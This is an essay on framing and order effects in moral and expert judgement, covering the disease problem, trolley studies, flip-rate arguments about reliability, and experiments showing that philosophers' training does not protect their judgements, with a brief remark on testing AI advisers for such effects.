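# Expert Judgement under Framing and Order Effects, and When to Trust AI Judgements

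## Framing effects, order effects and the question of trust

Framing effects and order effects are changes in judgement caused by how a question is presented. A framing effect comes from describing the same facts or options in different but equivalent words. An order effect comes from changing the order in which cases, evidence or options appear. Survey researchers had found examples of both by 1950, and about thirty years later the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named framing and ran the best-known experiment on it.

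Both effects matter for expertise because people consult experts on questions they cannot easily check. If a patient learns that a doctor would have given different advice had the same facts been worded differently, the patient has reason to doubt the advice, though how much reason is harder to determine than it seems.

### The disease problem

The standard example of framing is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, put to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In the problem, the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that experts expect to kill 600 people, and the students must choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of people saved, and a second group read descriptions in terms of people dying.

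| Version | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" (155 people) | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% | 78% |

The two versions describe the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome. B and D both give a one-in-three chance that everyone lives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the certain option, so a person can sensibly choose either, depending on their attitude to risk. Choosing the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other is much harder to defend. Yet support for the certain option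 fell from 72 per cent to 22 per cent when the wording changed.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. People in this model treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which depends partly on the wording of the problem. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" encourages them to start from 600 living people and count deaths as losses. In the model, the value v that a person attaches to a gain or loss flattens out as the numbers grow. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, or v(200) > 1/3 × v(600), so people prefer the sure gain to the gamble. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss. People in the model also underweight moderate probabilities,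 which makes the large uncertain gain less attractive and the large uncertain loss less frightening.

Tversky and Kahneman saw this reversal in students who answered a classroom questionnaire and were not experts in public health, but they mention seeing it among university faculty and physicians too.

### Two trolley cases in either order

Studies of order effects usually use the trolley problem, a pair of imaginary cases from moral philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a passer-by can pull a lever to send it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In the second, the passer-by can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy stranger into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but hesitate over pushing the stranger.

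Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, gave both cases to 62 law students in Italy. Some judged the lever case first, and others the stranger case. Pulling the lever was morally acceptable to 94 per cent of those who judged it first, but to only 78 per cent of those who had already judged the stranger case. Order hardly affected opinions about pushing the stranger, which 48 per cent found acceptable when it came first and 46 per cent when it came second. The order also changed how the students saw the act of pulling the lever. Only 29 per cent of the lever-first group thought it amounted to intentionally killing the one person, compared with 59 per cent of the stranger-first group.

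The sample is small. The main result compares 33 students out of 35 with 21 out of 27, so a handful of people account for the difference. But the pattern has appeared in other studies. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects results of this kind, and one of the largest shifts in the collection comes from *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), which used a series of five trolley cases. In that study, 32 per cent of participants said that the man at the switch should not turn the trolley when the series began with the most acceptable action, compared with 68 per cent when it began with the least acceptable. That study was also small, with 25 people in each order, and judgements about pushing a man again did not shift. A likely explanation for the difference between the two cases is that people who have just condemned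 one way of killing one person to save five feel some pressure to condemn the next, while approving of turning the trolley does not lead them to approve of pushing.

Moral philosophers know these cases well, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even a high level of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing and order effects.

### Distortion and random variation

Wording and order are examples of a distorting factor, which is any influence on a judgement that has no bearing on whether the judgement is true. Demaree-Cotton offers a plain case: whether it is wrong to turn the trolley cannot depend on whether the person describing the scene has a Scottish accent. Some distorting factors lie in the surroundings of the person judging, such as a bad smell in the room, and others in the way the options come to that person. (Philosophers often stretch "framing effect" to cover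 order as well. Psychologists mostly keep it for wording, and the narrower use is more convenient, because a judgement can be open to one influence and closed to the other.)

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas, each about sacrificing one person to save five, and rate them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed. On average, 14 per cent of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale between "should" and "should not", ranging from 8 per cent for the most stable dilemma to 20 per cent for the least. Few of these reversals look like considered revision. After a third round, people who said they had changed their minds through further thought or discussion accounted for only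 about a fifth of the reversals, and people who had reversed once were more likely than others to reverse again.

This kind of wavering is random variation. Unlike a framing effect, it has no direction that anyone could predict from the question. Some people drift one way and some the other, so the drifts tend to cancel in a large group, whereas a framing effect pushes many people the same way. Asking someone the same question five times and averaging the answers will reduce random variation, but if the wording is the same each time, its effect stays in the average.

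Experimenters use two designs to look for systematic shifts. In a between-subjects design, different people see each version, as in the disease problem. Experimenters assign the versions at random, so a gap between the groups as wide as 50 percentage points must come from the wording. This design shows the net shift in the group but cannot identify the people who would have answered differently, and if the wording moves people in opposite directions, the shifts offset each other. In a within-subjects design, the same people see both versions, so the experimenter can count those who change their answers. However, someone who notices that the second problem is the first in other words may repeat the earlier answer. People might also have changed their answers without a change in wording, so a careful experimenter needs to know how often they do so when the wording stays the same.

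The trolley experiments use the first design to measure order effects, because each student saw the cases in only one order and the comparison is between groups. They can look like the second design because every student judged both cases.

Between-subjects studies are far more common than within-subjects ones. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) gathered 109 articles on moral judgements about options described by their good or bad outcomes. They found 86 with a between-subjects design and 19 with a within-subjects design. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that between-subjects studies alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects. They have a point, since how often a particular judge would have answered differently is a question about individuals.

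### When a new wording carries new information

A shift counts as distortion only if the two versions are equivalent, and sometimes they are not. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes an old experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", others from one that started at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people on the first scale reported watching more than two and a half hours. People apparently took the scale as a hint about what is usual and answered accordingly. The hint may have misled them, but they could reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the scale knew something about normal viewing.

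Rewording a moral case can also change it without anyone noticing. Some experimenters replace a character called "Jim" with "you" and treat the difference as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is irrelevant, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities but nothing about Jim's, and these can affect whether an act is right.

The order of questions can also be informative. In another survey that Klein and colleagues describe, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should let American reporters in. The earlier question brings to mind fairness between the two sides, which is a good reason for the later answer. On this view, the people who got the questions in the other order had missed something. A defender of the trolley students could similarly argue that the stranger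 case might teach a person something about the lever case.

Even in the disease problem, the frames may not be equivalent. Program A is described as saving 200 people, with no mention of the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. Program C is explicitly described as leading to 400 deaths. A reader who interprets the programs this way makes no mistake in preferring A to C. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge a long debate over whether frames with the same literal meaning convey the same information, and reply that shifts in judgement between truly equivalent frames would still be evidence of unreliability. That is correct, but a critic can still ask whether the frames in each experiment were truly equivalent.

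### Framing and social priming in replication

Framing research developed alongside research on social priming, which held that slight, incidental cues change what people think and do. For example, briefly seeing an American flag was supposed to make Americans more conservative. When psychologists began repeating classic experiments on a large scale in the early 2010s, framing effects generally replicated, but many social priming effects did not.

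Klein and colleagues tested thirteen effects in 36 samples with 6,344 people. Ten replicated consistently, including the disease problem, the television scale and the question about foreign reporters. The two that clearly failed were both priming effects, one using flags and the other pictures of money. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) later reviewed 70 close replications of social priming experiments. Only 17 per cent gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, and all of those came from teams that included an original author. The 52 replications by independent teams all failed. A 2023 meta-analysis concludes that social priming is real, but it pools published studies, which gives misleading results when positive findings are more likely to be published.

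Publication bias also affects research on framing. McDonald and colleagues estimated the average effect of framing on moral judgements at 0.50 standard deviations in between-subjects studies. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.22 but did not eliminate the effect.

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, proposes that people hold several stable intuitions that contradict one another. If priming effects had also held up, framing would instead have been one more sign that almost anything can sway a judgement. Faced with the disease problem, Knobe finds the certain option right in the first version and the gamble right in the second, and is also sure that the right answer cannot differ between them. All three convictions persist, much as a visual illusion does after one has measured the lines. This account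 fits the disease problem well, but it probably makes moral judgement in general sound steadier than it is, given how many people reversed themselves within a week in the study of repeated dilemmas.

### From shifting answers to distrust

These findings provide the first step in an argument against relying on experts. The argument is that experts' judgements change with factors irrelevant to the truth, that judgements that change in this way are unreliable, and that nobody should trust an unreliable judge. Reliability here means the tendency of a person, method or system to give true or accurate judgements in a stated range of cases. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has made a similar argument about moral intuitions, concluding that nobody is justified in holding those open to framing effects without independent confirmation.

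The middle step rests on simple logic. If someone would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under an equivalent one, at least one answer is mistaken, and an observer can know this without knowing which. This is a rare advantage in fields such as ethics, which have no agreed list of right answers.

But the argument from framing and order effects establishes only that some judgements are wrong. Demaree-Cotton objects that a judgement is unreliable only when error is likely enough, and that few epistemologists demand perfection, since people are justified in believing most of what they see even though eyesight makes mistakes. So the size of the effect matters, and a statistically significant shift may reduce a judge's reliability only modestly. McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is too much depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and even an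 unreliable judge can be worth hearing when somebody else can check the answer.

The same reasoning applies when the judge is an AI system. People now ask language models, which are AI systems trained on text to generate text, about medicine, law and ethics. Many of these people cannot assess the answers themselves, like patients consulting a doctor. They usually give no thought to how they word a question or order its details, and they will not find out if another phrasing would have produced different advice. These effects are in one respect easier to study in a language model than in a person, because an investigator can ask one version of a question and then ask the other in a new conversation that has no record of the first. The stakes may also be higher, because a single system advises many people and any distortion in it can recur across all of their consultations.

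## How much reliability a framing effect takes away

Reliability comes in degrees. A judge who is right in 95 cases out of 100 is more reliable than one who is right in 70, but both may be worth consulting when the alternative is a guess. Reliability also varies with the kind of case. How far a framing effect should lower our trust therefore depends on how many judgements the effect makes wrong. Philosophers who accept the same experimental results have disagreed sharply about that number.

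### Sinnott-Armstrong's five steps

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong set out the sceptical argument in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008). In this debate, a moral intuition is a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from anything else. Demaree-Cotton reports the argument as follows.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
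2. Where framing effects can sway a moral intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing effects can sway moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The argument is against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified on their own. One version holds that an intuition is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even when the person cannot explain why the process is reliable. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, stress that moral judgements can still be justified, as long as people have reasons for them beyond the intuition itself.

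Sinnott-Armstrong declines to say exactly when a belief becomes too unreliable, but gives two clear cases. A process that is wrong at least half the time is not reliable, and a belief is not justified if its holder could reasonably put the chance of error as high as 45 per cent.

### How often the frame decides the answer

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step of the argument but disputes the second. An intuition is unreliable only if its chance of error is high enough, so she asks how likely the frame is to determine the judgement. A frame determines a judgement if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame changed. On the amended argument, Sinnott-Armstrong must show that frames are likely enough to determine moral intuitions in many circumstances. He writes of a "large" probability of error, but she complains that he never works it out from the studies.

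Demaree-Cotton's own method is to subtract the percentage of people who give an answer under one frame from the percentage who give it under the other. Suppose that 90 per cent of people call an act right under frame A and only 20 per cent do under frame B. Of every 100 people who saw frame A, 70 would have answered differently under frame B, so a person picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of holding a belief that the frame determined. The chance is higher, at 78 per cent, for those who said "right" under frame A, because the frame determined the answers of 70 of those 90 people. The ten who said "wrong" did so even though frame A favours "right", so they would presumably have said the same under frame B. She uses the average across both answers because people outside a laboratory seldom know which frame they are facing or which way it pushes them.

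In a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a known defect. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent when the friend came first. By Demaree-Cotton's method, the order determined 22 per cent of these comparisons and did not affect the other 78 per cent.

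She applied the method to published experiments on moral judgement, some of which had professional philosophers as participants. Most varied the order of cases, and a few varied the wording. Across 30 significant effects, an average of about 80 per cent of judgements would have stayed the same, with a range of 60 to 96 per cent for single effects. Four effects fell below 70 per cent. One of these came from replacing "Jim" with "you", and she doubts that this change is irrelevant. The other three came from Wiegmann and colleagues' small study of five trolley cases. The question after each case did not mention morality, so some participants may have answered on other grounds.

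Whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on the standard. Demaree-Cotton thinks it is enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn, though she admits her intuition about the cut-off is not strong. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, is less comfortable, because an irrelevant detail that can change one answer in five affects people's judgements a surprising amount, and there are probably other such details. In their study of repeated dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and that some moral mistakes lead to deaths.

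The direction of the errors might matter as well as their number. Demaree-Cotton suggests that people could tolerate more unreliability if framing only made them too strict about permissible acts and never led them to approve of wrong ones. This helps little in the trolley cases, because if turning the trolley is permissible, a person who is too strict to turn it lets five people die instead of one.

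### Hard cases and several frames at once

Even if the intuitions in these experiments were too unreliable, moral intuitions in general might not be. Demaree-Cotton points out that experimenters favour strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and that research outside ethics finds weaker framing effects where people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. Hardly anyone's view of torturing a child would depend on the wording. She seems right about the clearest cases, but the dilemmas may be less unusual than she supposes. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared answers to their dilemmas a week apart, the correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people were ranked identically both times. Earlier studies of other moral questionnaires had found correlations from 0.44 to 0.82, so the dilemmas did not stand out as unstable. But these correlations reflect random variation, and answers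 to a dilemma could be stable from week to week and still depend on framing.

People outside the laboratory may face several frames at once, which is a more serious difficulty. A juror hears the facts in a particular order and wording, and after some other case. If each of these frames independently had a 20 per cent chance of determining the judgement, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ for n frames, which is 36 per cent for two frames, 49 per cent for three and 59 per cent for four.

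Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody has tested whether frames combine in this way, and that even if they did, only intuitions susceptible to several frames would be affected. McDonald and colleagues agree that the combined effect of wording and order is unknown. The worry has become less pressing since social priming findings failed to replicate, which removed many suspected influences, such as the hot coffee and the dirty desk that The Experimental Philosophy Blog mentions. But three or four ordinary frames would still be enough to make intuitions unreliable if they acted independently.

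### Stable answers can be wrong

Demaree-Cotton treats judgements as 80 per cent reliable if framing leaves 80 per cent of them unchanged. Andow objects that this confuses reliability with consistency, because a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

The flip rate, f, is the share of judgements that would change if only the wording or order changed. Consider a yes-or-no question that people see in two equivalent versions, each half the time. People who flip are right under one version and wrong under the other, so they contribute f/2 to average accuracy. The remaining share, 1 − f, give the same answer to both versions and contribute between 0, if they are all wrong, and 1 − f, if they are all right. Average accuracy therefore lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2.

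| Flip rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 35% | 65% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A flip rate of 20 per cent is thus compatible with any accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent. A group's accuracy within that range depends on how many of its steady answers are true, and a framing experiment provides no evidence about that. A higher flip rate brings accuracy closer to 50 per cent from either above or below, so a group of people who were steadily wrong would do better if a frame swayed some of them.

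Sinnott-Armstrong gave 45 per cent as an example of an unacceptable chance of error. Framing effects alone could establish an error rate that high only if the flip rate reached 90 per cent, but the largest difference in Demaree-Cotton's survey was 40 points. As Andow observes, framing evidence can never show that intuitions are wrong more often than right, because the highest accuracy compatible with it never falls below 50 per cent. A sceptic who wants a stronger conclusion needs other evidence of error.

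A low flip rate doesn't show that intuitions are mostly true. Demaree-Cotton can partly answer this objection, because her main claim is only that framing effects are too weak to defeat whatever justification intuitions already have. She notes that removing an objection to a belief is different from supplying a reason for it. The arithmetic supports this claim better than her own figure does. A flip rate of 20 per cent means an error rate of at least 10 per cent, not 20, because each judgement that flips is right in one of the two versions.

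The bounds also depend on how often people see each version. If nine people in ten see the same wording, a flip rate of 20 per cent allows accuracy anywhere from 2 to 98 per cent. The rare wording causes few errors when the common one leads people to the right answer. But if the common wording misleads them, almost everyone who is susceptible to the framing gets the answer wrong, and nobody will notice that the versions disagree.

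### Opposite changes cancel in a group

The arithmetic above assumes we know the flip rate, but most experiments are between-subjects and do not measure it. Subtracting one group's result from the other's gives the flip rate only if everyone who flips does so in the same direction. Suppose 70 per cent of one group answer yes to version A and 50 per cent of another answer yes to version B. Each row below shows how 100 people might respond if they answered both versions, and all three rows fit those results.

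| Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20% |
| 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80% |

In each row, 70 people say yes to A and 50 say yes to B. In the bottom row, 50 people change from yes to no and 30 change from no to yes, so 80 answers change even though the share saying yes falls by only 20 points. In general, if the shares answering yes are p and q, the flip rate is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

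Real data can fit a very wide range of flip rates. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* includes answers to the disease problem from 42 countries. Of the people who read about lives saved, 66.2 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 36.5 per cent of those who read about deaths. These results fit any flip rate from 30 to 97 per cent. The top of that range is not believable, because about a third of people would have to gamble when reading about lives saved and choose the certain option when reading about deaths, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. For order effects, there is no such firm prediction about which way people will switch. One person might condemn turning the trolley because the stranger case has just made killing vivid, while another might find turning the trolley mild by comparison.

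This weakens Demaree-Cotton's survey. The differences she reports are the smallest flip rates that fit the data, so her average of 80 per cent of judgements unchanged is an upper limit. McDonald and colleagues make the related criticism that a difference between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgement would change, and that it hides variation among people and among kinds of intuition. Without data on individuals, we can't tell how far below 80 per cent the true figure is.

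Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected such data in a within-subjects study of four types of moral frame, so changes in opposite directions could no longer cancel out. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This is a narrower claim than the original argument, which was about moral intuitions in many circumstances. They describe all earlier empirical work on moral framing as between-subjects, although the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues includes some within-subjects studies.

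Some of the answers that change in such a study would have changed anyway. In the study of repeated dilemmas, 14 per cent of answers changed without any change of frame. If 30 per cent of answers changed between two wordings a week apart, and 14 per cent would have changed regardless of wording, the wording would account for about half of the changes.

Data on individuals can also show whether the changes are spread evenly. Demaree-Cotton raises the possibility that a flip rate of 20 per cent means a fifth of people are always affected by the frame, rather than everyone being affected a fifth of the time. She thinks the first might feel more worrying, and expects the truth to lie in between. The repeated dilemmas offer a hint, though they concern random variation rather than framing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 46 per cent of people reversed none of their six answers, 33 per cent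 reversed one, 16 per cent reversed two and only about 5 per cent reversed more. If framing follows a similar pattern, finding and ignoring a few suggestible judges would not solve the problem.

### The average effect in published studies

The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues gives the broadest estimate of how much wording changes moral judgements. It pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and measures effects by Cohen's d. For a between-subjects study, this is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups.

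The average effect in these units is 0.50 before correction for publication bias and 0.22 after it. As a rough guide, if attitudes follow a bell curve and half of one group approves of an option, an effect of 0.50 would put approval in the other group at about 69 per cent, and an effect of 0.22 would put it at about 59 per cent. The uncorrected estimate therefore corresponds to a gap of about 19 points, very close to the average of 20 in Demaree-Cotton's survey, yet McDonald and colleagues present their results as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Her survey also relied on published effects without correcting for bias, so her average is probably too large for the same reason as McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected average.

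The corrected effect of 0.22 is an estimate, and the true effect could be somewhat higher or lower. The literature had noticeably few small studies with weak effects, and an unusual number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used a standard procedure to correct the average: they added 93 hypothetical missing results until the distribution looked symmetrical, then recalculated it.

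Another limitation is that the disease problem and modified versions of it supplied about 85 per cent of the effects that the team compared by type of scenario. Demaree-Cotton left the problem out of her survey because it asks people to choose a programme, not whether either is morally right. The original problem also produced larger effects than the other scenarios taken together (0.55 against 0.46). The effects did not differ significantly by whether lives were at stake or whether the participants were students.

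Within-subjects studies gave an average effect of 0.67, which isn't directly comparable with 0.50 because it is the average change divided by the spread of the changes. If everyone moves by about the same small amount, that spread is tiny and the effect is large. Neither figure gives the flip rate, because an average shift of half a standard deviation could come from everyone leaning slightly further one way, with few changing sides, or from a minority reversing completely.

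### Frames that change only the strength of a judgement

Andow argues that a change in how strongly people lean one way matters even if their answer stays the same. Suppose people rate a claim from 1 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement), and the average is 1.2 under one frame and 2.5 under another. Most people disagree under both frames, so the flip rate may be close to zero, but the change of frame has turned firm disagreement into mild disagreement.

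The strength of a judgement matters because people weigh judgements against each other. Andow imagines John and Jane, who both think it is wrong to claim benefits one isn't legally entitled to, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane feels the reverse. They would answer every yes-or-no question alike but would probably design quite different benefits systems. A temporary influence can also have lasting results. Suppose a philosophy student always attends a class on climate justice straight after one on reproductive ethics, and this weakens the student's intuitions about future generations. The student may then dismiss certain arguments and never return to them.

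The experiments that Andow cites are less clear-cut than these examples. The largest effects come from Wiegmann and colleagues' trolley series, where three of the four shifts in average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale. In the fourth case, about opening a trapdoor, the averages were 3.24 and 2.12 on a six-point scale, both below the midpoint. But Demaree-Cotton's figures for that case also show a 28-point gap in the answers. Another of Andow's examples concerns how much control a person has over the outcome, which is not a moral judgement. So the data show that frames move ratings a long way, but they don't isolate an effect on strength alone. The argument doesn't need them to, because if frames can push people over the midpoint, they can surely also move those who started too far away to cross it.

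As a remedy, Andow proposes that philosophers use their intuitive answers but ignore how strongly they feel them. This would work only if the answers themselves were reliable enough, and Andow doubts that people can fully do it, since they may give strong feelings more weight without realising it.

### What happens on a second look

All of these measurements concern first answers, and experts often have time to reconsider. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment where 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then judged them again. At first, 62 per cent of the pairs received inconsistent ratings. A one-point difference counted as inconsistent, so this figure is not a flip rate. The average gap in an inconsistent pair was a little under two points, so many of the inconsistent ratings presumably differed in strength, not direction.

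On the second attempt people fully resolved 46 per cent of the inconsistencies, left 30 per cent as they were and made 7 per cent worse. Seeing both cases on one screen raised the share resolved to 52 per cent, from 38 per cent among people who again judged them on separate screens. A further group also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent, but this produced no statistically significant improvement. Some people openly recognised an inconsistency and still left it in place.

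*Fallible but improvable* concludes that nobody should dismiss people's moral judgements as unreliable merely because their first responses are often flawed. This is a fair objection to any argument for distrust that relies on first responses alone. But a more consistent judge is not necessarily a more accurate one. Someone who answers one version correctly and the other incorrectly can become consistent by changing either answer, and if they change the correct one, both answers will be wrong.

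## Whether philosophers' training protects their judgements

Most of the people in the experiments described so far had no training in philosophy. Philosophers can therefore reply that findings of distorted judgement in lay people do not count against trained philosophers, which is known as the expertise defence. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, gives the usual comparison with mathematics. Nobody distrusts professional mathematicians because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series, and perhaps nobody should distrust ethicists because ordinary people waver over trolley problems.

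Since 2012, several teams have presented cases to professional philosophers in different orders and wordings. The results mostly count against the claim that philosophers' training protects their judgements from such changes.

### What the defence has to show

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue in *Moral intuitions* that the defence depends on two factual claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that irrelevant factors influence them less. A difference alone is not enough, because the same factor could influence philosophers just as strongly in another direction. Egler and Ross (2018) add in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* that training may make philosophers better at some task, but this helps the defence only if it also guards against the particular distortions that critics have found. For example, a philosopher who is excellent at finding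 gaps in arguments can still judge a case differently because its description uses the word "die".

Evidence was scarce at first, so much of the debate concerned who had to supply it. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2011 that the initial presumption should favour professional philosophers, whom he took to be substantially more skilled at thought experiments than lay people. Kauppinen defends this presumption in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* and cites Williamson's related point that conducting a thought experiment is a special case of constructing and assessing an argument, which even the critics agree philosophers learn to do. Kauppinen adds that training should help philosophers to read a case as its author intended, ignore its incidental details and draw fine distinctions, such as the one between infringing a right and violating it. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues had argued in 2010 that the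 burden lay with those defending philosophers' expertise, because trainees in many other fields find out quickly and clearly when they have made a mistake, whereas philosophers get no such feedback on their intuitions.

A presumption matters most when there is no direct evidence. Once philosophers have taken the tests, their results should count for more than an analogy with mathematicians.

Rini separates two advantages philosophers might have. Their intuitions might be better, in that distorting factors affect them less, or they might have ordinary intuitions but use them better, by recognising the doubtful ones and leaving them out of their theories. The idea of sorting intuitions goes back at least to 1951, when John Rawls proposed relying on "considered judgments", which people make confidently about fairly easy cases and hold to over time. Reversing the order of two cases tests whether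 philosophers have better intuitions, but an experimenter has to look at their conclusions to test whether they use their intuitions better.

Philosophers would not need the defence if lay intuitions were sound. Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that early experiments made people's intuitions look less stable than they are. That may well be right about philosophy as a whole, but framing and order effects keep reappearing in trolley cases and the disease problem, so ethicists still have to address them.

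### Wording and order effects in 497 philosophers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed up their 2012 experiment. In the earlier experiment, philosophers and other people judged pairs of cases in either order. Some pairs were trolley cases, while others compared identical acts of drunk driving, one harmless and one fatal, or compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Across all three kinds of case, they found no evidence that order affected philosophers less than other people. Kauppinen reports that 54 per cent gave the lever case and the stranger case the same rating when the lever case came first, against 73 per cent when it came second.

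For the 2015 study, they e-mailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States. The sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. A randomly chosen half were asked to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before the question appeared. Everyone judged two trolley cases and then two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

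To measure the framing effect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared answers to whichever of these two problems each participant saw first. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble in the "die" version and 32 per cent in the "saved" version, a gap of 47 percentage points. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent, a gap of 40. Even at the end of the confidence interval most favourable to philosophers, the wording would shift their answers by about 35 points, only slightly less than the 40 for the other academics.

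Answers to the second problem were closer to an even split, presumably because people wanted to be consistent with the choice they had just made. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite this pattern as evidence against the suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If that were the explanation, a given wording should produce the same choices whether the problem came first or second. Philosophers who knew the numbers were meant to be exact should also have shown a smaller effect.

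In the trolley cases, each participant rated two responses to a runaway boxcar from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was diverting the boxcar with a switch (the lever case). The other was either pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor. Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the other two acts moved by half a point or less. As a result, more people gave both acts the same rating when the lever case came second.

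| Participants | Other case | Same rating, lever case first | Same rating, lever case second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Either | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Either | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers as a whole shifted by about 14 points, less than the 21 and 24 points in the full sample. This is the closest the study comes to supporting the defence, but the trend towards smaller order effects in philosophers was not statistically significant. Ethicists, however, shifted by 30 points. Their larger shift may also be due to chance, because the comparison included only 99 ethicists and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many comparisons of this kind.

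The instructions to reflect led people to spend about twice as long on the trolley cases and made them more likely to rate the two acts differently. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease-type problems still affected their answers as much as everyone else's.

Of the 497 philosophers, 77 per cent said they were familiar with trolley problems and the main principle that philosophers use them to test, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion on the subject before the study, and 20 per cent considered themselves experts on it. For framing effects, the figures were 62, 26 and 13 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that any of these groups resisted the effects better than other philosophers did. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but on the trolley cases they tended to be more affected than the other philosophers.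 The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still would not expect an author who knew the trolley problem as well as Judith Jarvis Thomson to change her answer with the order of the cases.

### The puzzle of familiar cases

Rini had already pointed out that order effects are odd in people who know the cases. Most ethicists have taught the trolley problem, and some have published on it. When a survey raises it again, they can repeat the view they already hold. The order of the cases should then not affect their answer, even if it distorted their judgement years ago.

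Rini suggests four reasons why some philosophers' judgements still shifted: they may not have known the cases, answered without paying attention, never formed a view, or held unstable views. Rini argues that only instability would threaten the defence, and only in philosophers who think their views are stable. Those who know their views are unstable will presumably not base a theory on them.

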